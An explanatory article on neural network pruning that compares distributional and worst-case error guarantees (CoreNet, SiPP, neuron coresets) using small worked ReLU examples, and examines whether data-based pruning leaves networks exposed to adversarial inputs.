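# Worst-case guarantees for neural network pruning, and why compression based on data can fail on adversarial inputs

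## What pruning changes and what can be promised about it

Neural network pruning removes parts of a trained network (the original network) to make a smaller one (the pruned network) that needs less memory and computation. Engineers use it to fit networks onto small devices such as phones and sensors, and published methods go back at least to 1990. Pruning works because trained networks tend to have far more adjustable numbers than their task needs, so developers can often delete most of them with little loss of accuracy. Most methods choose what to delete by a rule of thumb, but a few come with a mathematical bound on how much the pruned network's output can differ from the original network's. These bounds are of two kinds, and the difference between them matters a great deal when someone is trying to make the network fail.

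### A layer of four neurons

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. Training sets the weights and biases. The most common choice of function in many modern networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, according to Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025) in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*. ReLU replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged, so ReLU(s) = max(0, s).

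Suppose a toy network receives the brightness of two pixels, each between 0 and 1, and has to report which is brighter. It has one hidden layer of four neurons, without biases, and produces two scores, "left" and "right". The higher score is its answer.

| Neuron | Weight on left pixel | Weight on right pixel | Weight into "left" score | Weight into "right" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
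| 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

With brightness 0.6 on the left and 0.4 on the right, neurons 1 and 2 each compute 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. Neuron 3 computes 0.2. Neuron 4 gets −1.4, which the ReLU turns into 0. The "left" score is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 and the "right" score is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the network correctly outputs "left".

Weight pruning, or unstructured pruning, sets single entries of this table to zero. Neuron pruning deletes a whole row, removing the neuron and every weight into and out of it. In convolutional networks, which process images, the equivalent of a neuron is a filter, a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image. Deleting a filter also deletes the map of values it produces and the next layer's weights applied to that map. Removing neurons, filters or other whole units is commonly called structured pruning.

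### What each kind of removal saves

Deleting neuron 2 leaves a table of three rows, with 12 numbers instead of 16, so any processor does a quarter fewer multiplications. Likewise, a layer of 512 filters that loses 128 becomes an ordinary layer of 384. *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0* (Baltieri and Peruzzi, 2026), a white paper on chips for small devices, describes structurally pruned networks as usable immediately on standard hardware, whereas scattered zeros speed up a network only if the chip supports them.

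Scattered zeros save nothing by themselves, because a processor takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. To benefit from them, software must store only the surviving weights and their positions, which also take up memory. In *Heterogeneous Structured Pruning Under Resource Constraints for Hardware-Efficient Large Language Models*, Barker, Paraskeva and colleagues (2026) calculated the memory needed for one 2560 × 2560 layer of a language model. With half of the weights kept, the common "compressed sparse row" format needs about 1.50 times the memory of the unpruned layer. A weight takes 16 bits and its column index another 32, so each surviving weight takes 48 bits. Keeping half of them therefore takes an average of 24 bits per original weight, compared with 16 before pruning. On these figures, the format saves memory only when fewer than a third of the weights remain. Structured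 pruning, which removes whole attention heads or channels, reduces the same layer to 0.50 times its original size.

Similarly, removing most of a layer's weights may not make it faster. Barker and colleagues wrote sparse routines for an Nvidia Jetson, a small edge computer, and on its graphics processor the most fine-grained routine was slower than the unpruned layer even with most weights removed. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) also reports a prohibitive computing overhead for unstructured sparsity in a Llama-1B layer at 5 per cent density, using PyTorch's standard routines. A compromise is 2:4 sparsity, which keeps two weights in every four consecutive ones. The positions of the kept weights fit into four bits per group, so the layer shrinks to 0.5625 times its original size. Tasou and colleagues put the speedup at nearly twofold on Nvidia chips with circuits for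 this pattern.

Weight pruning is still useful because it can usually remove a larger share of the weights than structured pruning before accuracy suffers, as *PQuantML* (2026) and Tasou and colleagues both observe. But on an ordinary chip, removing 90 per cent of the weights does not necessarily make a network ten times smaller or ten times faster.

### Accuracy, approximation error and robustness

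Test accuracy is the share of held-out examples that a network classifies correctly. Measuring it requires correct labels, and the result is an average over the particular examples in the test set.

The approximation error of a pruned network at an input x is |f(x) − g(x)|, where f(x) is the output of the original network and g(x) is the output of the pruned one. If the networks output several scores, the error is the largest absolute difference between corresponding scores, though some papers add the differences up instead. The error does not depend on the correct label, so it is positive if the pruned network corrects a mistake of the original and zero if it repeats the mistake with identical scores.

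A pruned network can be as accurate as the original and still give different answers. In *Data-Independent Neural Pruning via Coresets*, Mussay, Braverman and colleagues (2019) pruned LeNet-300-100, a small network for handwritten digits, from 267,000 parameters to 26,000. Its error rate on test images fell slightly, from 2.16 to 2.03 per cent. Because the error rate changed, the two networks must have given different answers on at least some of the images. Part of the improvement came from fine-tuning, which is further training of the pruned network on data to recover accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned the network after pruning each layer. Many developers alternate pruning and fine-tuning, removing a small percentage of the weights each time.

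Robustness concerns adversarial inputs, which an attacker chooses to make a network err, often by slightly altering an ordinary input. For example, the toy network correctly classifies the input (0.6, 0.4) as "left". Suppose an attacker darkens the left pixel to 0.5 and brightens the right one to 0.45. The left pixel is still brighter, but neurons 1 and 2 now give 0.55 each and neuron 3 gives 0.4, so the network scores "left" at 1.1 and "right" at 1.2 and wrongly outputs "right".

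A pruned network that matches the original exactly also keeps its weaknesses. In this example, neurons 1 and 2 are copies of each other, so the developer can delete neuron 2 and double the outgoing weight of neuron 1 from 1 to 2. The pruned network then gives the same scores as the original on every possible input. Its approximation error is zero everywhere, which is the best any pruning method could achieve, but the attacker's input still fools it, with scores of 1.1 and 1.2.

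The approximation error needed to change an answer depends on the margin, which is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. The toy network's margin is 1.0 at (0.6, 0.4) but only 0.1 at the attacker's input. If pruning shifts each score by at most ε, the top score can fall by ε while its rival rises by ε, so the answer cannot change if the margin exceeds 2ε. This applies to wrong answers as well as right ones, so a bound on approximation error limits the new mistakes that pruning can introduce but not the mistakes the original network already makes.

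### Two guarantees and where the input stands in them

Here err(x) is the approximation error at x, D is the probability distribution of ordinary inputs, and X is a stated set of allowed inputs. ε is the error the user will accept, and δ is a small probability of failure. Pruning algorithms with proven guarantees often choose what to keep partly at random, so the probabilities below also account for the algorithm's random choices.

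A distributional guarantee reads: for x drawn from D, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ε. In symbols,

P over the pruning and over x ~ D [ err(x) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

A worst-case guarantee reads: with probability at least 1 − δ over the pruning, the error is at most ε for all x in X. In symbols,

P over the pruning [ err(x) ≤ ε for all x in X ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Baykal, Liebenwein and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Dependent Coresets for Compressing Neural Networks with Applications to Generalization Bounds*, prove a statement of the first kind for CoreNet, an algorithm that uses sample inputs to estimate how much each weight matters. Mussay and colleagues (2019) prove one of the second kind for neuron coresets, which are small reweighted subsets of a layer's neurons. Their set X is a ball containing all inputs whose length (Euclidean norm) is at most some β. The paper's abstract states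 the bound for any input, but the theorems cover only inputs in this ball. The first positive theorem omits the words "for all x", though its proof and both corollaries include them.

The toy network shows how much a guarantee depends on where x comes from. Neuron 4 is active only when the right pixel is more than three times as bright as the left. Suppose that this happens in 1 per cent of the images in D, and that a developer deletes the neuron. For an image drawn from D, the approximation error is then zero with probability 0.99, so the pruned network meets a distributional guarantee with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, which looks excellent. But an attacker can send a black left pixel and a white right one. The original "right" score for this input is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10 and the pruned score is 6, so the error is 4. The pruned network still answers "right", because the "left" score is 0, but in a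 deeper network the same error could affect a much closer decision. A worst-case guarantee for this pruning over all brightness pairs therefore needs an ε of at least 4.

A probability over x ~ D applies only to inputs drawn at random from D, so it doesn't constrain an attacker who picks the rare case every time. The worst-case guarantee covers every input in X, and its only probability is over the pruning run, which the developer carries out before the attacker sends anything. The attacker can still send an input outside X, such as one longer than β, if the device doesn't reject it.

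Mussay and colleagues conclude that methods relying on the statistics of a data set "are vulnerable to adversarial attacks". This claim is stronger than the guarantees support. A distributional guarantee does not cover an attacker's input, but that does not show that the error there is large. The experiments in the 2019 paper measure accuracy and average error on ordinary test images and include no attacks.

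The distributional guarantee is also weaker than it looks for ordinary users, because one probability covers both the pruning and the input. With δ = 0.01, the share of D on which the pruned network misses the bound averages at most 1 per cent over many runs of the algorithm. A developer has only one run, and Markov's inequality guarantees only that, with probability at least 0.9, that network misses the bound on at most 10 per cent of D. Baykal and colleagues note that replacing δ by δ/n extends the guarantee to n random inputs at once, while the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of n. This helps with a long stream of ordinary inputs but not with an attacker, who has infinitely many inputs to choose from and draws none of them at random.

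A third statement lies between these two and can be mistaken for the worst-case one: for each x in X, with probability at least 1 − δ over the pruning, err(x) ≤ ε. Suppose X contains a thousand inputs, and each run of the pruning algorithm pushes the error above ε on exactly one of them, chosen uniformly at random. Any particular input stays within ε with probability 0.999, but every pruned network fails on one input, and an attacker who has a copy of the network can search for it. To hold against an attacker who chooses x after the pruning, the guarantee must put "for all x" inside the probability: with probability at least 1 − δ over the pruning, err(x) ≤ ε for all x in X.

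The values of ε in the published bounds are not directly comparable, because the bounds differ in the kind of error they limit and where they limit it, as well as in their quantifiers. Baykal and colleagues bound the relative error of the final scores, so each score of the pruned network lies within a factor of 1 ± ε of the original. The neuron-coreset theorems bound the absolute error of the sums that enter the next layer, one layer at a time.

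### Data and guarantees are separate properties

Data-dependent pruning uses the network's activations, losses or gradients on sample data to choose what to remove, while data-independent pruning uses only the weights. Both kinds include methods with proven bounds and methods without them.

| | Proven bound on approximation error | No proven bound |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses with sample data | CoreNet (Baykal and colleagues): distributional guarantee | Wanda: scores each weight by its size times the norm of the input it multiplies, measured on a calibration sample |
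| Chooses from the weights alone | Neuron coresets (Mussay and colleagues): worst-case guarantee | Magnitude pruning: keeps the largest weights |

A calibration sample is the small set of inputs that a data-dependent method runs through the network. Barker and colleagues give the scores for the two methods without bounds. Magnitude pruning ranks a weight by |W|, and Wanda ranks it by |W| · ‖X‖. The factor ‖X‖, the only part computed from data, is the Euclidean norm of the corresponding input feature over the calibration sample.

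Magnitude pruning is the oldest of the four ideas and has no proven bound, even though it uses no data that could mislead it. Suppose a neuron has 101 inputs between 0 and 1, with one weight of 1 and a hundred weights of 0.1. If pruning keeps only the largest weight, the weighted sum falls from 11 to 1 when every input is 1. The worst error of any given pruning over a bounded set of inputs is finite, and in this example it is 10. "No proven bound" means that the method neither controls this error nor ties it to how much it removes.

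Ignoring data does not by itself give a pruning method a guarantee for every input, though the literature sometimes implies that it does. *Data-Independent Structured Pruning of Neural Networks via Coresets* (Mussay, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) states that the accuracy of a data-independent method "is guaranteed for any input", and gives as examples two methods that rank filters by their weights, one of which keeps the filters with the largest norm. Neither has such a guarantee. The paper's introduction states, more accurately, that earlier work generally lacks provable guarantees, and the paper later reports the finding that keeping the largest-norm filters does not approximate the network well. Ignoring data does prevent an unrepresentative sample from skewing which filters these methods keep.

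The word "accuracy" in that sentence is a second mistake, and it affects the coreset method too. The coreset theorem bounds approximation error, which guarantees a correct prediction only where the original network is correct by a large enough margin. The bound also covers only the network the algorithm produces. Fine-tuning that network changes its weights, and the bound does not automatically hold for the new ones.

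## Pruning from a data sample, and the inputs it misses

In data-dependent pruning, the developer usually runs a calibration sample through the original network, records how strongly each neuron responds, and uses these records to score every neuron or weight. The method then keeps the parts with high scores, or draws parts at random with a preference for high scores, and deletes the rest. Some methods then adjust the surviving weights to compensate for the deleted ones. Wanda and SparseGPT, two methods for language models, also start from activations on a calibration sample. In all of these methods, a part that does nothing on the sample gets a low score, even if it matters on other inputs.

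### Scores based on activity

The simplest rules use only a neuron's activity. Mussay and colleagues describe a 2016 method by Hu and colleagues that runs a large validation set through the network, deletes neurons with weak activations and retrains, repeating the cycle several times. They also describe a 2018 method by Dubey and colleagues that begins by discarding filters according to the average size of their activations over the training set.

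Ranking neurons by average activation can undervalue a neuron that seldom fires but fires strongly. A neuron that outputs 50 on one input in a thousand and 0 on the rest averages 0.05, so it ranks below a neuron that always outputs 0.1. This ranking also ignores outgoing weights, and a very active neuron hardly matters if those weights are close to zero.

A network with two inputs, four ReLU neurons without biases and one output shows how a score computed from a calibration sample can be misleading. The sample consists of the inputs (3, 1) and (2, 1).

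| Neuron | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight | Activation at (3, 1) | Activation at (2, 1) | Activation at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Neuron 4 fires only when the second number is larger than the first, which never happens in the sample, so any rule based on activity ranks it last. Deleting it leaves the output at 8 for (3, 1) and at 6 for (2, 1), so the approximation error on the sample is zero. At (1, 3), which has the same norm as (3, 1), the original network outputs 1 + 3 + 4 + 3 × 2 = 14. The pruned network outputs 8, an error of 6 that testing on the two sample inputs cannot reveal.

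### How CoreNet scores and draws weights

CoreNet, the algorithm by Baykal and colleagues, scores each weight by how much it contributes to the neuron it feeds. Take one neuron in the next layer. Let w_j be its incoming weights, all positive for now, and a_j(x) the activations they multiply. The share of weight j in the neuron's sum at input x is

r_j(x) = w_j a_j(x) / Σ_k w_k a_k(x).

The sensitivity of the weight is its largest share over the calibration sample S:

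s_j = max over x in S of r_j(x).

In the example, the four outgoing weights have shares of 3/8, 1/8, 4/8 and 0 at (3, 1), and 2/6, 1/6, 3/6 and 0 at (2, 1). Taking the maximum for each weight gives sensitivities of 0.375, 0.167, 0.5 and 0. A weight that matters for only one sample input therefore still scores highly, whereas an average could give it a low score.

CoreNet then draws m weights at random with replacement, picking weight j with probability q_j = s_j / T, where T is the sum of the sensitivities. Here T is 1.042 and the probabilities are 0.36, 0.16, 0.48 and 0. Each draw of weight j adds w_j / (m q_j) to that weight's new value. A weight that is never drawn stays at zero, which removes it from the network.

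Dividing by q_j makes the estimate correct on average. At (3, 1), a single draw estimates the output as 3/0.36 = 8.33, 1/0.16 = 6.25 or 4/0.48 = 8.33, depending on which weight is drawn. These estimates average exactly 8, the true output, when weighted by their probabilities. They are also fairly close to 8, so a few draws are enough. If CoreNet instead picked each of the four neurons with equal probability, a single draw would give 12, 4, 16 or 0. These estimates also average 8, but CoreNet would need many more draws to get reliably close to it.

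Suppose CoreNet makes two draws and picks neuron 3 both times. The neuron's outgoing weight becomes 2 / (2 × 0.48) = 2.08, so it gives 8.33 at (3, 1) and 6.25 at (2, 1), close to the original 8 and 6. At (1, 3) it gives 8.33 instead of 14. Reweighting makes up for what the deleted neurons contributed on the sample, so it doesn't account for neuron 4, which contributed nothing there.

Real networks also have negative weights, so CoreNet prunes the positive and negative incoming weights separately and subtracts the results. This can magnify the error. If the positive part is 10 and the negative part is 9, the true sum is 1. An error of 1 per cent in each part can turn this into 10.1 − 8.91 = 1.19, which is off by 19 per cent. The algorithm measures the effect with the ratio

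Δ(x) = Σ_k |w_k a_k(x)| / |Σ_k w_k a_k(x)|,

which is 19 in this case. For each layer ℓ it averages the ratio over the sample, takes the largest average of any neuron, and adds a safety term κ to get an estimate Δ̂_ℓ. Errors from early layers pass through all the later ones, so CoreNet demands more accuracy early on. In a network with L layers, counting the input as layer 1, the relative error it allows in layer ℓ is

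ε_ℓ = ε / (2(L − 1) · Δ̂_ℓ · Δ̂_(ℓ+1) ⋯ Δ̂_L).

The number of draws for each group of weights is m = 8 T K log(8η/δ) / ε_ℓ², rounded up. Here η is the number of neurons after the input layer, and K is a constant that describes the data.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem of Baykal and colleagues covers any ε and δ between 0 and 1. It states that CoreNet returns a pruned network g such that

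With probability at least 1 − δ over both the pruning and an input x drawn from D, every score of g(x) is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the same score of f(x).

The number of non-zero weights in g is at most the sum, over all layers ℓ and all neurons i in them, of

32 (L − 1)² (Δ̂_ℓ ⋯ Δ̂_L)² T_i K log(8η/δ) / ε², rounded up, plus 1,

where T_i is the sum of the sensitivities of the weights into neuron i. The calibration sample must contain K′ log(8ηη*/δ) independent draws from D, rounded up, where η* is the number of neurons in the widest layer and K′ is another constant.

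K and K′ come from an assumption about the data. Let M_j be the largest share that weight j takes on inputs from D, ignoring cases of probability zero. The theorem assumes that there are universal constants K and K′ such that, for every weight,

P over x ~ D [ r_j(x) ≤ M_j / K ] ≤ exp(−1/K′).

This assumption means that, for each weight, an ordinary input has a reasonable chance of producing a share that is a sizeable fraction of the weight's largest share. The proof needs this because it uses the sample to identify which weights matter. If the assumption holds, the probability that n independent sample inputs all leave the share at or below M_j / K is at most exp(−n/K′). If at least one input brings the share above M_j / K, the sensitivity understates the weight's largest share by a factor of at most K. The proof then uses this to limit how far a single draw can differ from the true sum,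 and Bernstein's inequality gives the number of draws.

A further assumption about cancellation is that very large values of Δ(x) are exponentially rare under D, so that the sample average plus the safety term is a fair upper estimate for a new input.

The assumption about shares nearly rules out weights that matter a great deal only on rare inputs, which are the weights an attacker would look for. Suppose a neuron fires on only 1 per cent of inputs. The shares of its outgoing weights are then zero with probability 0.99, so exp(−1/K′) must be at least 0.99 and K′ at least 99.5. For LeNet-300-100, the small digit classifier from the previous section, log(8ηη*/δ) is 18.4 when δ is 0.01, so the theorem requires a calibration sample of more than 1,800 images. If the neuron fires on one input in 10,000, the sample must contain about 184,000 images, but MNIST, the data set usually used to train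 this network, has only 70,000. A developer who does not know how rarely the important neurons fire cannot tell whether the sample is large enough.

The theorem's bound on the size of the pruned network is also very loose at this scale. With the algorithm's prescribed κ of about 219, each Δ̂ for LeNet-300-100 is at least 220. Even in the last layer, where CoreNet allows the largest error, the formula requires more than 170 million draws to approximate an output neuron with only 100 incoming weights. With so many draws, CoreNet would keep practically every weight except those whose sensitivity is zero or very close to it, which are the weights that contribute almost nothing on the sample. The theorem can therefore hardly explain the compression seen in experiments.

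Baykal and colleagues pruned fully connected networks with two to five hidden layers without retraining them. The networks shrank to about 15 per cent of their original size on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, without a significant loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they shrank to about 50 per cent. CoreNet did better than uniform sampling and several standard ways of thinning out a matrix. These results are good evidence that sensitivity identifies the weights that matter for ordinary images. The measurements were averages over an unseen test set, so they provide little evidence about rare inputs.

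A variant called CoreNet+ also deletes any neuron whose largest activation over the sample is zero, along with its incoming and outgoing weights. Baykal and colleagues expect this to leave the output almost unchanged "with reasonable probability". Their assumption about shares supports this for a new input drawn from D, since a neuron that contributes to some ordinary inputs would probably have been active in the sample. The assumption doesn't support it for (1, 3) in the example if D only produces inputs whose first number is larger. Another variant, CoreNet++, guards against unlucky draws by pruning the weights into each neuron several times and keeping the version with the lowest error on fresh validation inputs. But if the validation set has no input like (1, 3), removing neuron 4 doesn't increase the measured error of any version.

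### From weights to whole filters

CoreNet removes scattered weights from fully connected networks, which does little for speed on ordinary chips. Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2019), in *Provable Filter Pruning for Efficient Neural Networks*, extended the idea to whole neurons and filters. A filter feeds many neurons in the next layer, so its sensitivity is its largest share in any of them:

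s_j = max over x in S, and over neurons i in the next layer, of w_ij a_j(x) / Σ_k w_ik a_k(x).

A filter gets a high score if it matters greatly to even one neuron on one sample input. As before, the general version treats positive and negative contributions separately. The algorithm makes (6 + 2ε) T K log(4η*/δ) / ε² draws, rounded up, picking filters with probability proportional to this score. It deletes the filters it never drew, along with the next layer's weights on their output, and reweights that layer's remaining weights.

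Their theorem for a single layer uses a calibration sample of independent inputs from D, with size proportional to log(η*/δ). The algorithm keeps O(T log(η*/δ) / ε²) filters, where O(·) hides a constant factor. For x drawn from D, with probability at least 1 − δ, every sum entering the next layer is within a factor 1 ± ε of its original value. A second theorem, for the whole network, gives the same guarantee as CoreNet's theorem when the sample has K′ log(4η/δ) inputs, rounded up. The pruned network has O(Σ_ℓ L² (Δ_ℓ ⋯ Δ_L)² T_ℓ log(η/δ) / ε²) filters, where T_ℓ is the sum of the sensitivities in layer ℓ.

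Both theorems make the same kind of assumption as CoreNet's, applied now to the filter's largest share in any neuron of the next layer. Liebenwein and colleagues call it mild and note that uniform, Gaussian and exponential distributions satisfy it. But the share of a ReLU neuron that is inactive on most inputs follows none of these distributions. It is usually zero, and the assumption then holds only with a large K′. In practice the researchers used at most 256 calibration inputs. A neuron that is active on 1 per cent of inputs stays inactive on all 256 with probability 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8 per cent. For a neuron that is active on one input in a thousand, the probability is 77 per cent.

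Developers normally start from a target size rather than a target error, so the algorithm searches for the ε at which the formula's layer sizes add up to that target. This is a sensible way to divide the available filters among the layers, since it leaves more of them where the output is hard to approximate. But the value of ε depends on K, which a developer can't calculate without knowing D, so the ε it finds is not a verified error.

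The filter scores worked well in practice. On CIFAR-10, Liebenwein and colleagues removed 94.3 per cent of the parameters of VGG16, a widely used image classifier, and its error rate rose by 0.50 percentage points, from 7.11 per cent. A method that ranks filters by the size of their weights removed only 80.1 per cent and raised the error rate by 1.11 points. These networks were repeatedly pruned and retrained, so the comparison is between final networks, which the theorem no longer covers. The researchers also pruned a network that predicts steering angles for an autonomous car, this time without fine-tuning, and their method gave a lower test loss than the competing ones at every level of pruning they tried. This experiment tests the scores more directly, but it still uses ordinary data.

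*SiPPing Neural Networks* (Baykal, Liebenwein and colleagues, 2019) returned to pruning single weights and adapted the sensitivity score to convolutional and recurrent networks. Its method, SiPP, has three variants. SiPPDet keeps the weights with the highest sensitivities, and the relative error it adds to a sum is at most a constant times the total sensitivity of the weights it deletes. SiPPRand draws weights at random and has a relative error of order √(T/N) after N draws. SiPPHybrid calculates both bounds for each group of weights and uses the method with the smaller one. The main theorem limits the length of the error vector to ε times the length of the original output, with probability at least 1 − δ over the pruning and the draw of x. This is weaker than CoreNet's guarantee for each score, because a small score can change a lot relative to its size while the vector as a whole changes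 little.

In the four-neuron network, SiPPDet would delete neuron 4 first, and its error bound would be a constant times zero. That bound is correct for both sample inputs, but at (1, 3) the actual error is 6 out of 14, or 43 per cent.

Sensitivity scores did not always beat simpler ones. When Baykal and colleagues pruned trained networks and retrained them at length, SiPP performed about as well as magnitude pruning, which uses no data. When they instead pruned networks before training and removed more than 90 per cent of the weights, magnitude pruning fell to 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing, while SiPPHybrid still performed well. Long retraining probably repairs much of the harm from a poor choice of weights to remove, at least on images like those used for retraining.

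### Why the scores use a sample

These algorithms derive from older coreset methods, which define sensitivity by the supremum, the largest share over every input that D could produce. Liebenwein and colleagues give two reasons for taking the maximum over a sample instead. The sample maximum is easy to compute without knowing D, and it focuses on inputs likely to occur in practice, which reduces the number of draws and therefore the size of the pruned network.

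The four-neuron network shows how many draws this can save. If inputs could be any pair of numbers, neurons 1 and 4 would each have a supremum of 1, because neuron 1 fires alone at (1, −1) and neuron 4 fires alone at (−1, 0). Neurons 2 and 3 would have suprema of 0.25 and 0.5. The total would be 2.75 instead of 1.04, so the formula would require about 2.6 times as many draws for the same ε. For a developer who only ever sees inputs like (3, 1), most of the extra draws would be wasted.

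Pruning from a data sample is reasonable for a device that receives ordinary inputs. It is riskier when someone else chooses the inputs, because the extra parts kept when a network is pruned for the worst case over all inputs are exactly the ones needed for unusual inputs.

### Does relying on data make a network vulnerable?

Mussay and colleagues go further and argue that data-dependent methods are vulnerable to attack because adversarial inputs "do not follow [the data set's] statistics". But as discussed in the previous section, the lack of a guarantee does not show that the error is large. Whether a harmful input exists near ordinary ones depends on the network.

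In the four-neuron example, neuron 4 outputs zero wherever the first number is at least as large as the second. The nearest point to (2, 1) on the boundary of this region is (1.5, 1.5), 0.71 away. After shifting (2, 1) by less than that, the pruned network's output still exactly matches the original's. For (3, 1), the distance to the boundary is 1.41. The error of 6 occurs at (1, 3), which is 2.83 from (3, 1), nearly as far as (3, 1) is from zero. An attacker limited to slight alterations of ordinary inputs could not exploit this error.

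Pruning can create a new mistake near an ordinary input x if it removes a silent neuron that an attacker can activate by changing x slightly. A first-layer neuron with weights p whose sum at x is −c starts to fire only after a change of length more than c / ‖p‖, and a change of length r can raise its activation to at most r‖p‖ − c. In deeper layers, the effect also depends on how much the earlier layers magnify the change. Deleting a neuron is therefore somewhat safer if its sums were strongly negative on the whole calibration sample than if it only just failed to fire. Pruning can also do harm without deleting a silent neuron, if the remaining neurons make up for the deleted ones at x but not after the change.

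The resulting error must also be large enough to change the answer. Suppose the four-neuron network raises an alarm when its output exceeds 10. At (1, 3), the original network outputs 14 and raises the alarm, while the pruned network outputs 8 and does not. An attacker starting from (2, 1) has to move the input just past (1.73, 2.35), a distance of 1.37, to make the networks disagree. This is almost twice the distance at which neuron 4 begins to fire, because a slight activation isn't enough to cross the threshold. In a larger network, the outgoing weights must also carry the difference to the final scores without other neurons cancelling it, and the device must accept the altered input.

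Finally, even a proven disagreement near an ordinary input means that pruning made the network less robust only if the original network is right there and the pruned one is wrong. If (1, 3) really calls for an alarm, the pruned network misses it. If it does not, the original network raises a false alarm, and pruning has removed a mistake that an attacker could have exploited. Measuring how often each case occurs requires attacking both networks.

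The inference is much more plausible if the attacker can send any input up to a certain norm, because they can then send (1, 3) however far it is from the sample. A large trained network has many neurons that are inactive on a few hundred calibration inputs, and it would be surprising if none of them affected the answer on any allowed input. This is not a proof, however, and it depends on what the method removed.

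The use of data is not in itself what leaves these networks exposed. Magnitude pruning, which uses no data, would keep neuron 4 because it has the largest outgoing weight, and would remove one of the other three. The error at the ordinary input (3, 1) would then be 3, 1 or 4, depending on which neuron was removed. A developer who deletes neuron 4 because of the sample can still work out a bound for every input. The deletion changes the output by 3 · max(0, x₂ − x₁), which is at most 3 × √2 × √10 ≈ 13.4 for any input no longer than (3, 1). This worst-case guarantee is valid even though the choice was made from data, but it is a poor one when ordinary outputs are around 8. Mussay and colleagues are therefore right that scores computed from a sample do not supply such a guarantee, but wrong to suggest that data-dependent pruning rules one out.

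### What a better calibration sample can repair

The developer could use a wider sample. If the developer adds (1, 3) to the two inputs in the example, neuron 4 has a share of 6/14 on that input, and the four sensitivities become 0.375, 0.214, 0.5 and 0.429. Neuron 4 moves from last place to second, so the developer would probably keep it.

This protection raises the sum of the sensitivities from 1.04 to 1.52, so the formula requires 46 per cent more draws. If the device has room for only three neurons, a method that keeps the highest scores now deletes neuron 2 instead. Without reweighting, this gives an error of 1 at (3, 1), where there was none before, and an error of 3 at (1, 3). The developer avoids a large error on an unusual input but gets smaller errors on all three.

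More ordinary data helps with inputs that are rare but do occur. If a neuron fires on one input in a thousand, a developer needs about 4,600 independent inputs to have a 99 per cent chance of seeing it fire at least once. Deliberately including unusual conditions, such as poor lighting or a rarely used category, can achieve the same with far fewer inputs. But no number of draws from D will include an input that has probability zero under D.

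A developer can also add adversarial inputs to the sample, but whether this helps depends first on the scoring rule. If the score is a maximum over the sample, a single added input can raise it, as happened with neuron 4. Adding ten adversarial inputs to a thousand ordinary ones barely changes an average, however, so a rule such as the one by Dubey and colleagues might still discard a filter that only those ten activate.

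The attack also has to find inputs on which the pruned network goes wrong, and an attack on the original network may not. In the alarm example, the smallest change to (3, 1) that makes the original network raise a false alarm takes it just past (3.5, 1.5). Neuron 4 outputs zero there too, so adding this adversarial input to the sample leaves the neuron's sensitivity at zero, and the method still deletes it. The developer would have to look for inputs on which the original and pruned networks differ most, add those to the sample and prune again. However, the new pruned network differs from the original on other inputs, and an attacker who obtains a copy can search for them after the developer has stopped.

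Adding attacked inputs also changes what the theorems guarantee, because they require the sample to be drawn independently from D. If one input in ten comes from a fixed, randomised attack on the original network, D becomes a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, and the guarantee covers a random draw from this mixture. If the overall failure probability is δ, the failure probability on attacked inputs can be as high as 10δ, because all the failures may occur on those inputs. The guarantee does not cover a different attack, or the worst input that the same attack could find with more time.

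## Pruning with an error bound for every bounded input

CoreNet gives neuron 4 in the four-neuron example a score of zero because the neuron never fires on the calibration sample. A developer can avoid this without collecting more data by calculating the most each neuron could contribute on any allowed input. The calculation takes one line of algebra per neuron, and the neuron coresets of Mussay and colleagues build on it.

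### Scoring a neuron by its largest possible contribution

Take one neuron in the next layer. The current layer sends it the sum Σ_j w_j φ(p_j · x), where x is the input to the current layer, p_j holds the incoming weights of neuron j, w_j is its outgoing weight (positive for now) and φ is the activation function. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, p_j · x is at most ‖p_j‖ ‖x‖. Since ReLU never decreases, every input with norm at most β satisfies

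w_j φ(p_j · x) ≤ w_j φ(β‖p_j‖) = s_j.

An input of length β in the direction of p_j reaches this bound, so s_j is the neuron's sensitivity over the whole ball of allowed inputs. Computing it requires only the weights and β.

The rest works as in CoreNet, except that the algorithm samples whole neurons. It draws m of them, picking neuron j with probability s_j / T, where T is the sum of all the s_j. It then reweights the neurons it drew and deletes the others.

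In the four-neuron example, let β be √10 ≈ 3.16, the norm of both (3, 1) and (1, 3). The total T is then 24.2.

| Neuron | Norm of incoming weights | Outgoing weight | Largest contribution s_j | Probability | CoreNet's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.16 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1 | 4.47 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 3 | 13.42 | 0.55 | 0 |

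Neuron 4 was certain to be deleted and is now the most likely to be kept. In a ReLU layer without biases, β multiplies every s_j equally, so it cancels out of the probabilities and affects only the size of the error.

Suppose the algorithm makes three draws and picks neurons 4, 4 and 3. The new outgoing weights are 3.61 for neuron 4 and 1.80 for neuron 3, and neurons 1 and 2 are removed. The pruned network outputs 7.2 at (3, 1), where the original outputs 8, and 14.4 at (1, 3), where the original outputs 14. Its largest error in the ball is 2.24, at (2.24, −2.24). Deleting only neuron 4 can cause errors of up to 13.4 in the same ball, as calculated in the previous section.

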